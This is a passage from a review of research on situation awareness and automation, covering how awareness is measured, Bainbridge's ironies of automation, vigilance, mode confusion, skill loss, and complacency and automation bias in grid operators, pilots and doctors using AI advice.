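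The signals therefore contain some information about awareness. But every volunteer contributed data to both the training and test sets, so the results do not show that a model would work on a new person. Each score was also a running average over three trials, so neighbouring scores shared some of the same answers. Smith and colleagues doubt that the predictions are accurate enough yet for a system that intervenes in real time.

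In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) began with 212 event reports from Chinese nuclear plants. Five experts rated 11 influences in these reports, such as training, stress and interface quality. From these ratings and further expert judgements, the team built a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how likely an operator is to have adequate awareness under given conditions. The model updated this probability over time using skin conductance and pupil size. The team then ran a simulated steam generator leak with 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators.

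The network's estimates differed from the SAGAT scores by only about 2%, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the four SAGAT scores ranged only from 0.778 to 0.791. A constant guess of 0.77 would have been slightly closer on average. The paper also describes only two pauses for SAGAT questions, so it is unclear where four scores came from. In the network, poor training and stress were the main contributors to lost awareness, but experts had supplied many of its probabilities, so this result partly repeats what they already believed.

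Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network on the 11 influences, and it predicted overall SART scores with an average error of 13.8%. Since those scores are self-ratings, the network may be predicting how confident and busy the operators felt more than what they knew.

### Does awareness predict performance?

If awareness matters, people who have more of it should usually perform better. In her 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley reported average correlations with performance of 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. A correlation of 0.46 means that differences in awareness statistically account for about 21% (0.46 squared) of the variation in performance.

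Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or close to it. Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers and found 241 reported correlations, 124 of which this rule had excluded. When they included them all, the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29, which is enough to explain about 8% of the variation. The true average may be lower still, because 14 of the papers mentioned a total of 139 further results in too little detail to include.

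Endsley also gave a paper full marks for prediction if it contained at least one significant correlation. The median paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has about a 41% chance of finding a given correlation significant. If the three tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79%. Most papers would therefore get full marks even though most individual tests would not be significant.

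A fuller meta-analysis, *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2021), found a similar result, with an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance across 678 effects from 77 papers. The plausible range for an individual effect ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings better awareness might go with slightly worse performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combined 265 effects from 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance.

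Situation awareness scores are modestly associated with the quality of operators' decisions, and the strength of the association varies widely between settings. A display that improves operators' SAGAT scores may therefore do little for their decisions, so a developer who wants to claim that it makes the grid safer needs to measure the decisions too.

### The circularity objection

John Flach raised a more basic objection in 1995, in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*. Suppose an investigator concludes that an operator let a line overload because they had lost situation awareness. If the only evidence of that loss is the overload itself, the explanation is circular, because it only renames the error.

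Flach still thought the term was useful for marking out a problem to study. Billings largely agreed. He wrote in his commentary that nobody should use the concept to explain a human error, but he accepted that researchers could study how people acquire awareness and what they know as a result.

The objection applies especially to accident statistics. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that found lack of awareness to be the leading causal factor. As with Endsley's figure of 88%, nobody had tested the crews' awareness beforehand.

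In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism to related terms such as complacency. They argued that a good explanation breaks a failure into parts that researchers can examine, whereas these terms substitute one broad label for another. Such an explanation of the overload might cover which screens the operator opened, what those screens showed and what a colleague said on the telephone. Dekker and Hollnagel also thought the terms were so flexible that no observation could disprove a claim about them.

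Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that awareness is distinct from performance and that researchers can check it against the true state of the system. The concept also helps in diagnosis, since an operator who lacks awareness needs a different remedy from one who is overloaded. They added that good routine performance can hide poor awareness until something unexpected happens. This may partly explain the modest correlations, because a simulated grid that mostly runs itself will stay within its limits whether or not the operator understands it.

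Endsley made a similar reply in 2015, pointing out that researchers measure awareness directly and separately from performance. In her view, investigators who find that an operator lost awareness should ask what in the displays, the automation or the training caused the loss, rather than blame the operator.

These replies succeed when someone has measured awareness before the outcome. In the invented session, the researchers know at the freeze that the operator expects to have 20 minutes. They can predict that the operator will act too late, then restart the simulation to test the prediction. It would be wrong if the operator still acted in time, perhaps because a colleague spoke up. The modest correlations also support the view that awareness scores don't merely restate performance, since scores that did would correlate with it almost perfectly.

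After a real accident, investigators have no SAGAT score. They can avoid the circular reasoning Flach objected to only if they have evidence from before the outcome, such as a recorded call in which an operator says that a line is in service when it is not.

The complaint that no result could prove the theory wrong is harder to answer. Endsley justified leaving out the non-significant correlations by saying that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance. This is reasonable, because knowing the voltage in the north may not help with an overload in the south. But if researchers decide what was relevant after seeing which correlations were significant, no result can count against the theory. To test the theory, they would have to say in advance which answers should predict which actions, for instance that operators who overestimate the time left before the grid becomes insecure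 will redispatch later.

Measuring awareness first does not establish cause either, because skilled operators may both know more and act better without the knowledge causing the better actions. Stronger evidence would come from experiments that change what operators can know, for example by adding a solar forecast to half the control desks, and then compare awareness and decisions. A score also does not supply the detailed explanation that Dekker and Hollnagel wanted. The profile of four, three and one shows that the operator's problem is projection, but not why the operator expected the flow to rise so slowly.

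Measuring situation awareness also requires someone to decide what operators ought to know. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, criticise human factors for designing around work as planners imagine it, which always differs from the work people do. They describe operating-room staff who reconfigured a new patient monitor before every procedure and came to call the result the "normal" screen. The paper does not discuss situation awareness, but questions written from the monitor's original design might have missed what those staff relied on. Someone writing SAGAT questions for a grid control room faces the same risk if they work from the procedures and never watch a shift.

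### Awareness across people and equipment

Neville Stanton and colleagues question whether awareness belongs to individuals. In their theory of distributed situation awareness, which underlies the British electricity study in the previous section, awareness arises from exchanges between people, screens and documents. Analysts typically use interviews and communication records to identify the information people used. They then draw the pieces of information as a network and mark who or what held each one at each stage.

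Suppose the lead operator cannot say during a freeze whether the parallel line is in service. The wall diagram shows that it is out, and the second operator arranged the repair. Under SAGAT, this is a gap in the lead operator's perception. An analyst who follows Stanton might see no failure, as long as the lead operator gets the information when needed. SPAM would give an intermediate result, because the lead operator could look at the wall.

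Endsley objects that a display can hold information but cannot understand it. Measuring awareness before the outcome does not settle this disagreement, because the two sides would still differ about whose awareness to measure. The better method depends on which failure a control room wants to prevent. If the worry is that software will fail or show the wrong network, SAGAT is useful because it tests what operators know with the screens blank. If the worry is that a neighbouring control room will not pass on news of an outage, studying how information moves between the two rooms is likely to reveal more.

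However, the distributed view is harder to test in advance. An analyst who reconstructs the network of information after an incident already knows what went wrong, so the circularity objection applies too. Researchers also lack an established score for the awareness of a whole system. One review that Moens and colleagues cover found that researchers had measured system awareness with SART and eye tracking, which both collect data from individuals.

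## Why do people lose track of a process that a machine is running?

Designers often automate a task because a machine does it faster or more reliably than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over if it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that this arrangement leaves operators badly prepared for the moments when the process depends on them. The paper is under five pages long, mostly concerns process plants such as chemical works, and reports no new experiment. Some of its claims are now supported by much stronger evidence than others.

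### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for any of them. The two most important are checking that the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

Taking over requires skills that people keep only by using them. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and in few steps, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge expected that skilled operators who had only monitored for a long time would perform like beginners. They would also struggle to tell whether a swing came from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what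 they use often. She worried that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process, and building one takes time. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a machine gets no such preparation and, if the problem is urgent, must act on very little information.

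Operators are asked to monitor a computer that was given the task because it makes decisions better than a person. It may also decide faster and weigh more factors, so a person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

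She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice in ordinary work. At one automated plant she knew of, the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

The paper became one of the most cited in human factors. According to the editorial *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, Google Scholar counted 2,826 citations after 40 years. The paper's argument combines several mechanisms that researchers have had to test separately.

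### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search for submarines before they began to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a simplified version of the task, in which a pointer moved round a blank dial one small step a second. Observers had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened 12 times each half hour at irregular intervals. In a two-hour session, they missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the fourth. Researchers call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

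Bainbridge cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Mackworth's figures show a milder decline. Most of it came early, and at the end observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the double steps they were watching for. They also kept up their early performance when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

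Later researchers asked whether tired observers see less or merely report less. Signal detection theory, which SACRI also uses, measures the ability to tell signals from non-signals as

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

where *z* converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a normal curve. Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 84% to 72% over a session, while the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%. Then *d′* is about 2.64 both times. The observer can distinguish signals as well as before but has become more reluctant to report them. Raja Parasuraman found in 1979 that true losses of sensitivity occurred mainly when events came quickly and observers had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Clearer instructions about when to report a doubtful reading might help a reluctant observer, but would do little for one whose sensitivity had fallen.

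In her aviation talk, Endsley cited research in which people rated the workload of monitoring as high. People can also look at a screen while thinking about something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* compares supervisors of automation to readers who understand less of a text when their minds wander. A study of eye movements, *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, treats disengagement from a supervisory task as distinct from a fall in vigilance.

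Mackworth's percentages do not apply to a grid control room, where operators talk on the telephone, switch equipment and receive alarms. The nearest equivalent to his double step is a rare fault that sets off no alarm, such as a meter stuck at a plausible value.

### From active to passive processing

Operators can also understand less even while they keep watching. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, by Kaber and Endsley, describes a passive information processor as someone who observes another controller's actions and agrees or disagrees with them. An operator who works out a redispatch has to connect the readings with each other and with a goal, but one who only approves it can skip much of that thinking.

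Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this idea in 1995. Participants made decisions in a navigation task with five levels of automation, provided by an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a choice. At the first level, participants decided alone. At the second, the system gave advice. At the third, it chose an option but needed the participant's consent to act. At the fourth, it acted unless the participant vetoed its choice, and at the fifth, it acted without their input. The system later failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

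After the failure, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Participants had mainly lost comprehension. They still knew the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) applies this finding to drivers who monitor a car without controlling it. The participants' degree of control also mattered. According to *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of flight-deck research, intermediate automation made up for the loss of awareness under full automation.

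This pattern suggests that participants had not stopped watching, because they would then have known fewer of the basic facts. Skill loss is also an unlikely explanation, since they did not have years to forget how to do the task. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. They inferred this from the scores because nobody can observe the shift directly. Their laboratory task was also far simpler than running a grid.

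The out-of-the-loop problem is that people perform more slowly or poorly when they must take over a task from a machine. *Humanwashing* (2026) distinguishes a control loop from an information loop and argues that Endsley and Kiris were mainly concerned with the information loop. An operator who must click "approve" before every redispatch is in the control loop, but may know too little about the grid to be in the information loop.

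The problem also appears in newer experiments. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), participants directed simulated air traffic with automation that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, participants with less automation resolved it faster. Until the automation fails, good performance can hide the loss of situation awareness. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a route-planning experiment in which people performed better when the software proposed the path, but their situation awareness was significantly lower.

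Bainbridge suggested an explanation based on memory research, which had found that people remember information better the more they think about its meaning. Operators may therefore learn little about the process from a display that does all the interpreting for them.

However, automation does not always make people think less. Bainbridge cites a study in which pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. In those emergencies, the autopilot may have freed them to think ahead. In another study she cites, people with computer help still made all the decisions themselves, but checking the computer added to their workload and the system performed worse.

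### Lost feedback

A person who controls something directly learns from how it responds. Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel studied this in the late 1970s with a tracking task, in which a cursor had to follow a moving target. Some participants steered with a stick and others watched an autopilot steer. Participants had to report when the system's response to control changed abruptly. Those steering noticed sooner, probably because they could feel through the stick that their usual movements no longer worked.

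The advantage of manual control depends on how much else a person has to do. Bainbridge describes work by Ephrath and Young in which manual control worked better when there was only one thing to control, but an autopilot worked better in a complex cockpit simulator.

Automation can also remove the warning signs from a process. Suppose software now controls the export line from the earlier example. The flow is 170 MW, sunshine is adding 2 MW a minute, and the grid is no longer N-1 secure above 180 MW. The software keeps the flow from exceeding 178 MW by reducing the output of the solar farms, but it can cut at most 24 MW.

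| Minutes from now | Flow without the controller | Output cut | Flow on the operator's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 MW | 0 MW | 170 MW |
| 4 | 178 MW | 0 MW | 178 MW |
| 10 | 190 MW | 12 MW | 178 MW |
| 16 | 202 MW | 24 MW | 178 MW |
| 17 | 204 MW | 24 MW | 180 MW |

An operator who watches only the flow sees it hold steady for 12 minutes and then has one minute before it reaches 180 MW. If the controller failed completely at minute 16 and the farms returned to full output, the flow would jump to 202 MW, above the line's 200 MW rating. The operator could have spotted the problem earlier by watching how much output the controller had cut. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a failure in this way, by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. She recommended that automatic systems also watch for unusual movements in the variables they control, and that they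 fail obviously.

Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not realise how much correction the aircraft needed until the autopilot could no longer provide it. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

### Mode confusion

Many automatic systems have several modes, in which the same command has different effects. Mode confusion means believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied it in airliners with flight management systems, computers that guide the aircraft along a programmed route. In their 1994 simulator experiment, 20 experienced airline pilots made few errors in standard tasks. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the active mode and from gaps in their understanding of how the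 automation worked. These difficulties appeared mainly in unusual situations with little time.

Some modes also change without a new command, for instance when an aircraft reaches its target altitude and stops climbing. A pilot who misses the change may be surprised by what the aircraft does next. Endsley listed typical reactions in her talk, including "What is it doing now?" and "Why is it doing that?" She blamed complex systems, displays that did not make mode changes obvious, and too little training in rare modes.

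In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, and 87 people died. One likely explanation is that the crew wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a mode that set vertical speed, so entering 33 set a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. That would have been almost four times as fast as they intended, since a 3.3-degree descent at an approach speed of around 150 knots is just under 900 feet a minute. Endsley described the crash only as a possible mode error.

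Operators can know which buttons to press and still make such errors. *User Centered Design (VII)* cites research which found that pilots' training concentrated on the basic operation of automatic systems and gave much less attention to choosing a suitable mode for different circumstances.

A grid operator could make a similar mistake with automatic reclosing, which operators may switch off while crews work on or near a live line. Suppose the crew leaves, nobody switches reclosing back on, and lightning then trips the line. An operator who believes reclosing is on may wait for the line to return instead of reducing the flow on neighbouring lines. The operator can see that the breaker is open but is wrong about what will happen next.

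Operators may also spend too long trying to correct the automation. The crew near Cali needed several minutes to work out what their flight computer had done, while the aircraft kept descending. Endsley called this automation fixation and recommended training pilots to recognise when to switch to a lower level of automation.

### Skill loss

In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic. The pilots took over, the aircraft stalled and all 228 people on board died. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* points out that the pilots rarely flew by hand in mid-flight. But the cockpit recording shows that they were confused about what was happening, so we can't tell from this accident how much lack of practice contributed.

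For the 2014 paper *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

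These results support only part of Bainbridge's prediction. The pilots' hand skills had lasted better than she expected, but their cognitive skills were weak where she feared they would be. The experiment did not test the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost. The cognitive result is more relevant to grid operators, who can easily remember how to click a switch on a screen but may forget how to find a topological action without software.

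The most discussed evidence on AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced this kind of AI at the end of 2021. Afterwards the centres did some examinations with AI and others without, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

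| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which is unlikely to be chance. Inexperience does not explain the fall, because each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

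Critics objected that other things had also changed. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never received AI, so it could not separate the effect of AI from a change over time. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations with AI, which was also below the earlier rate without AI. If the tool helped at all, some other change may have made adenomas rarer or harder to find, although a large decline in the doctors' skill could also explain the figures. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations.

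Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have searched less thoroughly without the tool because they had got used to waiting for it to mark a growth, not because they had forgotten anything. A better study would give AI to some doctors and not to others, test both groups without it several times, and track where they looked.

### Which remedy fits which failure?

Endsley's taxonomy separates failures to notice from failures to understand or foresee. Skill loss causes a further kind of failure, in which the operator understands the situation but cannot act on it. The table applies these distinctions to the controller that protects the export line, at a moment when it has cut 20 of its 24 MW and has two minutes left.

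| Failure | The operator | How a simulator session could reveal it | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Has not checked how much output the controller has cut | Wrong answers about basic readings | An alarm before the controller runs out, or shorter spells of monitoring |
| Looking without understanding | Knows that it has cut 20 MW but thinks the steady flow means the line is safe | Correct readings, but wrong answers about what they mean or what will happen | A display of the time left, training in how the controller works, or a more active part in its decisions |
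| Understanding without being able to act | Knows that there are two minutes left but needs six to arrange a redispatch by hand | Correct answers followed by a slow or unsuitable action | Practice, a ready-made plan or an earlier handover |

The vigilance decrement and complacency mainly produce the first failure, and passive processing mainly produces the second. Mode confusion may belong to either, depending on whether the operator missed the mode indicator or saw it but did not know what the mode would do. The Polish colonoscopy results could reflect less searching or less skill, so it is unclear whether those doctors would benefit more from prompts to search thoroughly or from retraining.

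A remedy for one failure can make another worse. An alarm helps an operator who isn't looking, but operators who rely on it have less reason to follow the process and may understand little of the situation when it sounds. Hollnagel and Dekker apply Bainbridge's term "irony" to human factors engineering itself, because its usual solutions (training, procedures, design and more automation) can increase the problem they are meant to solve. To find out whether an alarm has helped, researchers would therefore have to test how quickly operators notice it, what they understand of the situation, and how well they take over.

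## Why do operators accept wrong advice and ignore correct warnings?

An alarm or a recommendation helps only if the operator gives it the right weight. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways of getting this wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to miss its failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. When the automatic navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have improved production.

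An operator who becomes more sceptical of every recommendation accepts fewer wrong ones but also rejects more right ones. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. An operator who accepts them all makes ten errors of misuse, and one who rejects them all makes 90 errors of disuse. To reduce both kinds of error, the operator needs to know enough about the tool or the grid to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

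### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a machine. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so an operator can have one without the other. They may trust a tool but have no time to start it, or doubt it but use it because they are too busy to do the work by hand.

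Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. Suppose a solar forecast is right on 95% of clear days but only 60% of foggy ones, and one day in seven is foggy. An operator who always expects it to be right 90% of the time is correct about the average, but trusts the forecast far too much in fog and slightly too little in clear weather. Lee and See would say that this operator's trust lacks specificity, because it does not change with what the tool can do.

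People base their trust on what a system has done, how it works and what its designers built it for. An operator who knows that the forecast works from satellite images, and that fog looks much like high cloud in them, might expect errors in the first fog of the year. The forecast's track record alone would give the operator no reason to expect them.

### Complacency

Complacency means checking an automatic system less than its actual reliability warrants. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

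In a simple flight simulation, twenty-four adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes. The software usually detected a fault, showed a red light and corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to respond. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks but warned them that the software was imperfect and they had to catch any faults it missed.

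For half the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block: 14 of the 16 for some participants and nine for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both halves. The group with varying reliability was soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off. The constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

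A missed fault does not by itself prove complacency, because someone who sensibly gives most of their attention to other work will sometimes miss a fault on a reliable gauge. But people who matched their checking to the software's reliability would have checked much more when the software missed seven faults in ten minutes than when it missed two. Detection did not differ significantly between these two constant-reliability conditions, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. The 1993 paper reports that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on competing work, and grid operators have a lot of competing work.

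The software in this experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes. A control room tool may go months without a serious failure, so it is much harder to work out how often an operator should check it.

Complacency is also not simply a trait of trusting people. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of failures when the automation's reliability was constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. They suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust, but say this needs more research.

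### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias means using a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an operator may overlook an overload because it isn't on the contingency list. It also leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine without checking, or even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator may, for instance, open a coupler on a tool's advice although the meters show that the line this is meant to relieve is already out of service.

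Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a 1999 experiment with 80 students, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and said what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

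| What the aid did | Events | Average correct without the aid | Average correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 71.85 (82%) | 83.03 (94%) |
| Stayed silent (any response counts as correct) | 6 | 5.82 (97%) | 3.56 (59%) |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | Had no instruction to follow | 2.08 (35%) |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3% of them. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Even so, they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They got about 11 more ordinary events right, but about six fewer of the 12 events where the aid gave no warning or a wrong instruction. If errors on those 12 had been twice as serious as the rest, the aid would have done more harm than good.

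The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overtrust does not explain these errors very well. However, students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, so people can apparently leave work to a machine even when they doubt it.

### Do expertise, training and colleagues help?

Pilots make the same errors. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

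In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which can affect teams as well as individuals. In their view, the two problems overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

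A second experiment in Skitka's NASA report supports most of this but qualifies the point about training. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. One group learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions, a second learned that they must, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

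Neither the prompt nor the second person made a significant difference. The second person was meant to help with monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to do, much as a second operator in a control room has other work. Students who had learned about the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, or 43%. That was about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after ordinary training. The training did not reduce errors of omission, perhaps because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas they have no cue to look when the system is silent.

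### Why operators ignore correct alarms

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They add that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is. Suppose software checks the grid once a minute for a dangerous condition that is present in one minute out of 1,000. It catches 99% of these events and gives a false alarm in only 1% of the quiet minutes. This is what happens over 100,000 minutes, or about ten weeks:

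| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Quiet minute | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of intervals with an event, *h* the share of events that the alarm catches and *f* the share of quiet intervals in which it sounds, then the share of alarms that are real is

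*ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)*

Minutes without an event are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Catching every event would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 50%.

Cutting false alarms usually means missing more events. Suppose the cut to 0.1% also reduced the share of events the system detects from 99% to 90%. Operators could still respond to more events than before. If they had been ignoring half of the earlier alarms, they would have responded to only about 50 of the 100 events. If they took all the rarer alarms seriously, they would respond to 90.

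An operator who has seen ten false alarms for every real one has good reason to doubt the next, but ignoring it would be a mistake because the alarm raises the chance of an event from 0.1% to 9%. With about 16 alarms a day, spending two minutes on each would take the control room about half an hour a day.

When this alarm is silent, the chance of an event is only about one in 99,000. Operators who check anyway will almost never find anything, so they will learn to stop checking. Operators can therefore learn to ignore the same alarm when it sounds and to rely on it when it is silent, so that they make both errors.

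### Professionals who receive wrong AI advice

Most recent experiments on AI advice come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with a suggested rating for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

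| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Experience still helped considerably, as it seemed to in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with only 20 trainees. But the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because the right suggestions probably helped.

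Large language models produce a similar mixture of benefit and harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered clinical questions more accurately with a language model (82.6%) than without one (70.8%). *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias towards a leading language model even when it was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found over-reliance among physicians who received suggestions while still gathering information.

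Other trials, reviewed in *AI Consilium* (2026), suggest that doctors also fail to use good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a later trial by the same group, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care, but took longer and did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but again doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

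Evidence from a real clinic is more reassuring about over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that assessed patients before they saw a specialist. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes of doctors who received these assessments from the notes of doctors who did not, which is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale. But doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result. The trial also did not test whether doctors would notice deliberately wrong assessments.

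How far these findings apply to grid operators probably depends on how easily operators can check the advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. An operator can test a proposed switching action with a power-flow calculation before carrying it out. A forecast of solar output is harder to check, because the operator may not know whether it was right until the forecast period arrives.

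### Do explanations reduce over-reliance?

*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors' scepticism about AI advice often arose because they couldn't see what evidence a language model had used, and that in high-risk cases they were unlikely to adopt its conclusions without a transparent justification. Explanations might therefore reduce disuse, but to reduce misuse as well they would have to help doctors recognise wrong advice.

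In the experiment with 46 physicians, the language model's answers came with sources, and the physicians judged whether each source supported the answer. The researchers then measured how often the physicians adopted correct advice and how often they resisted wrong advice.

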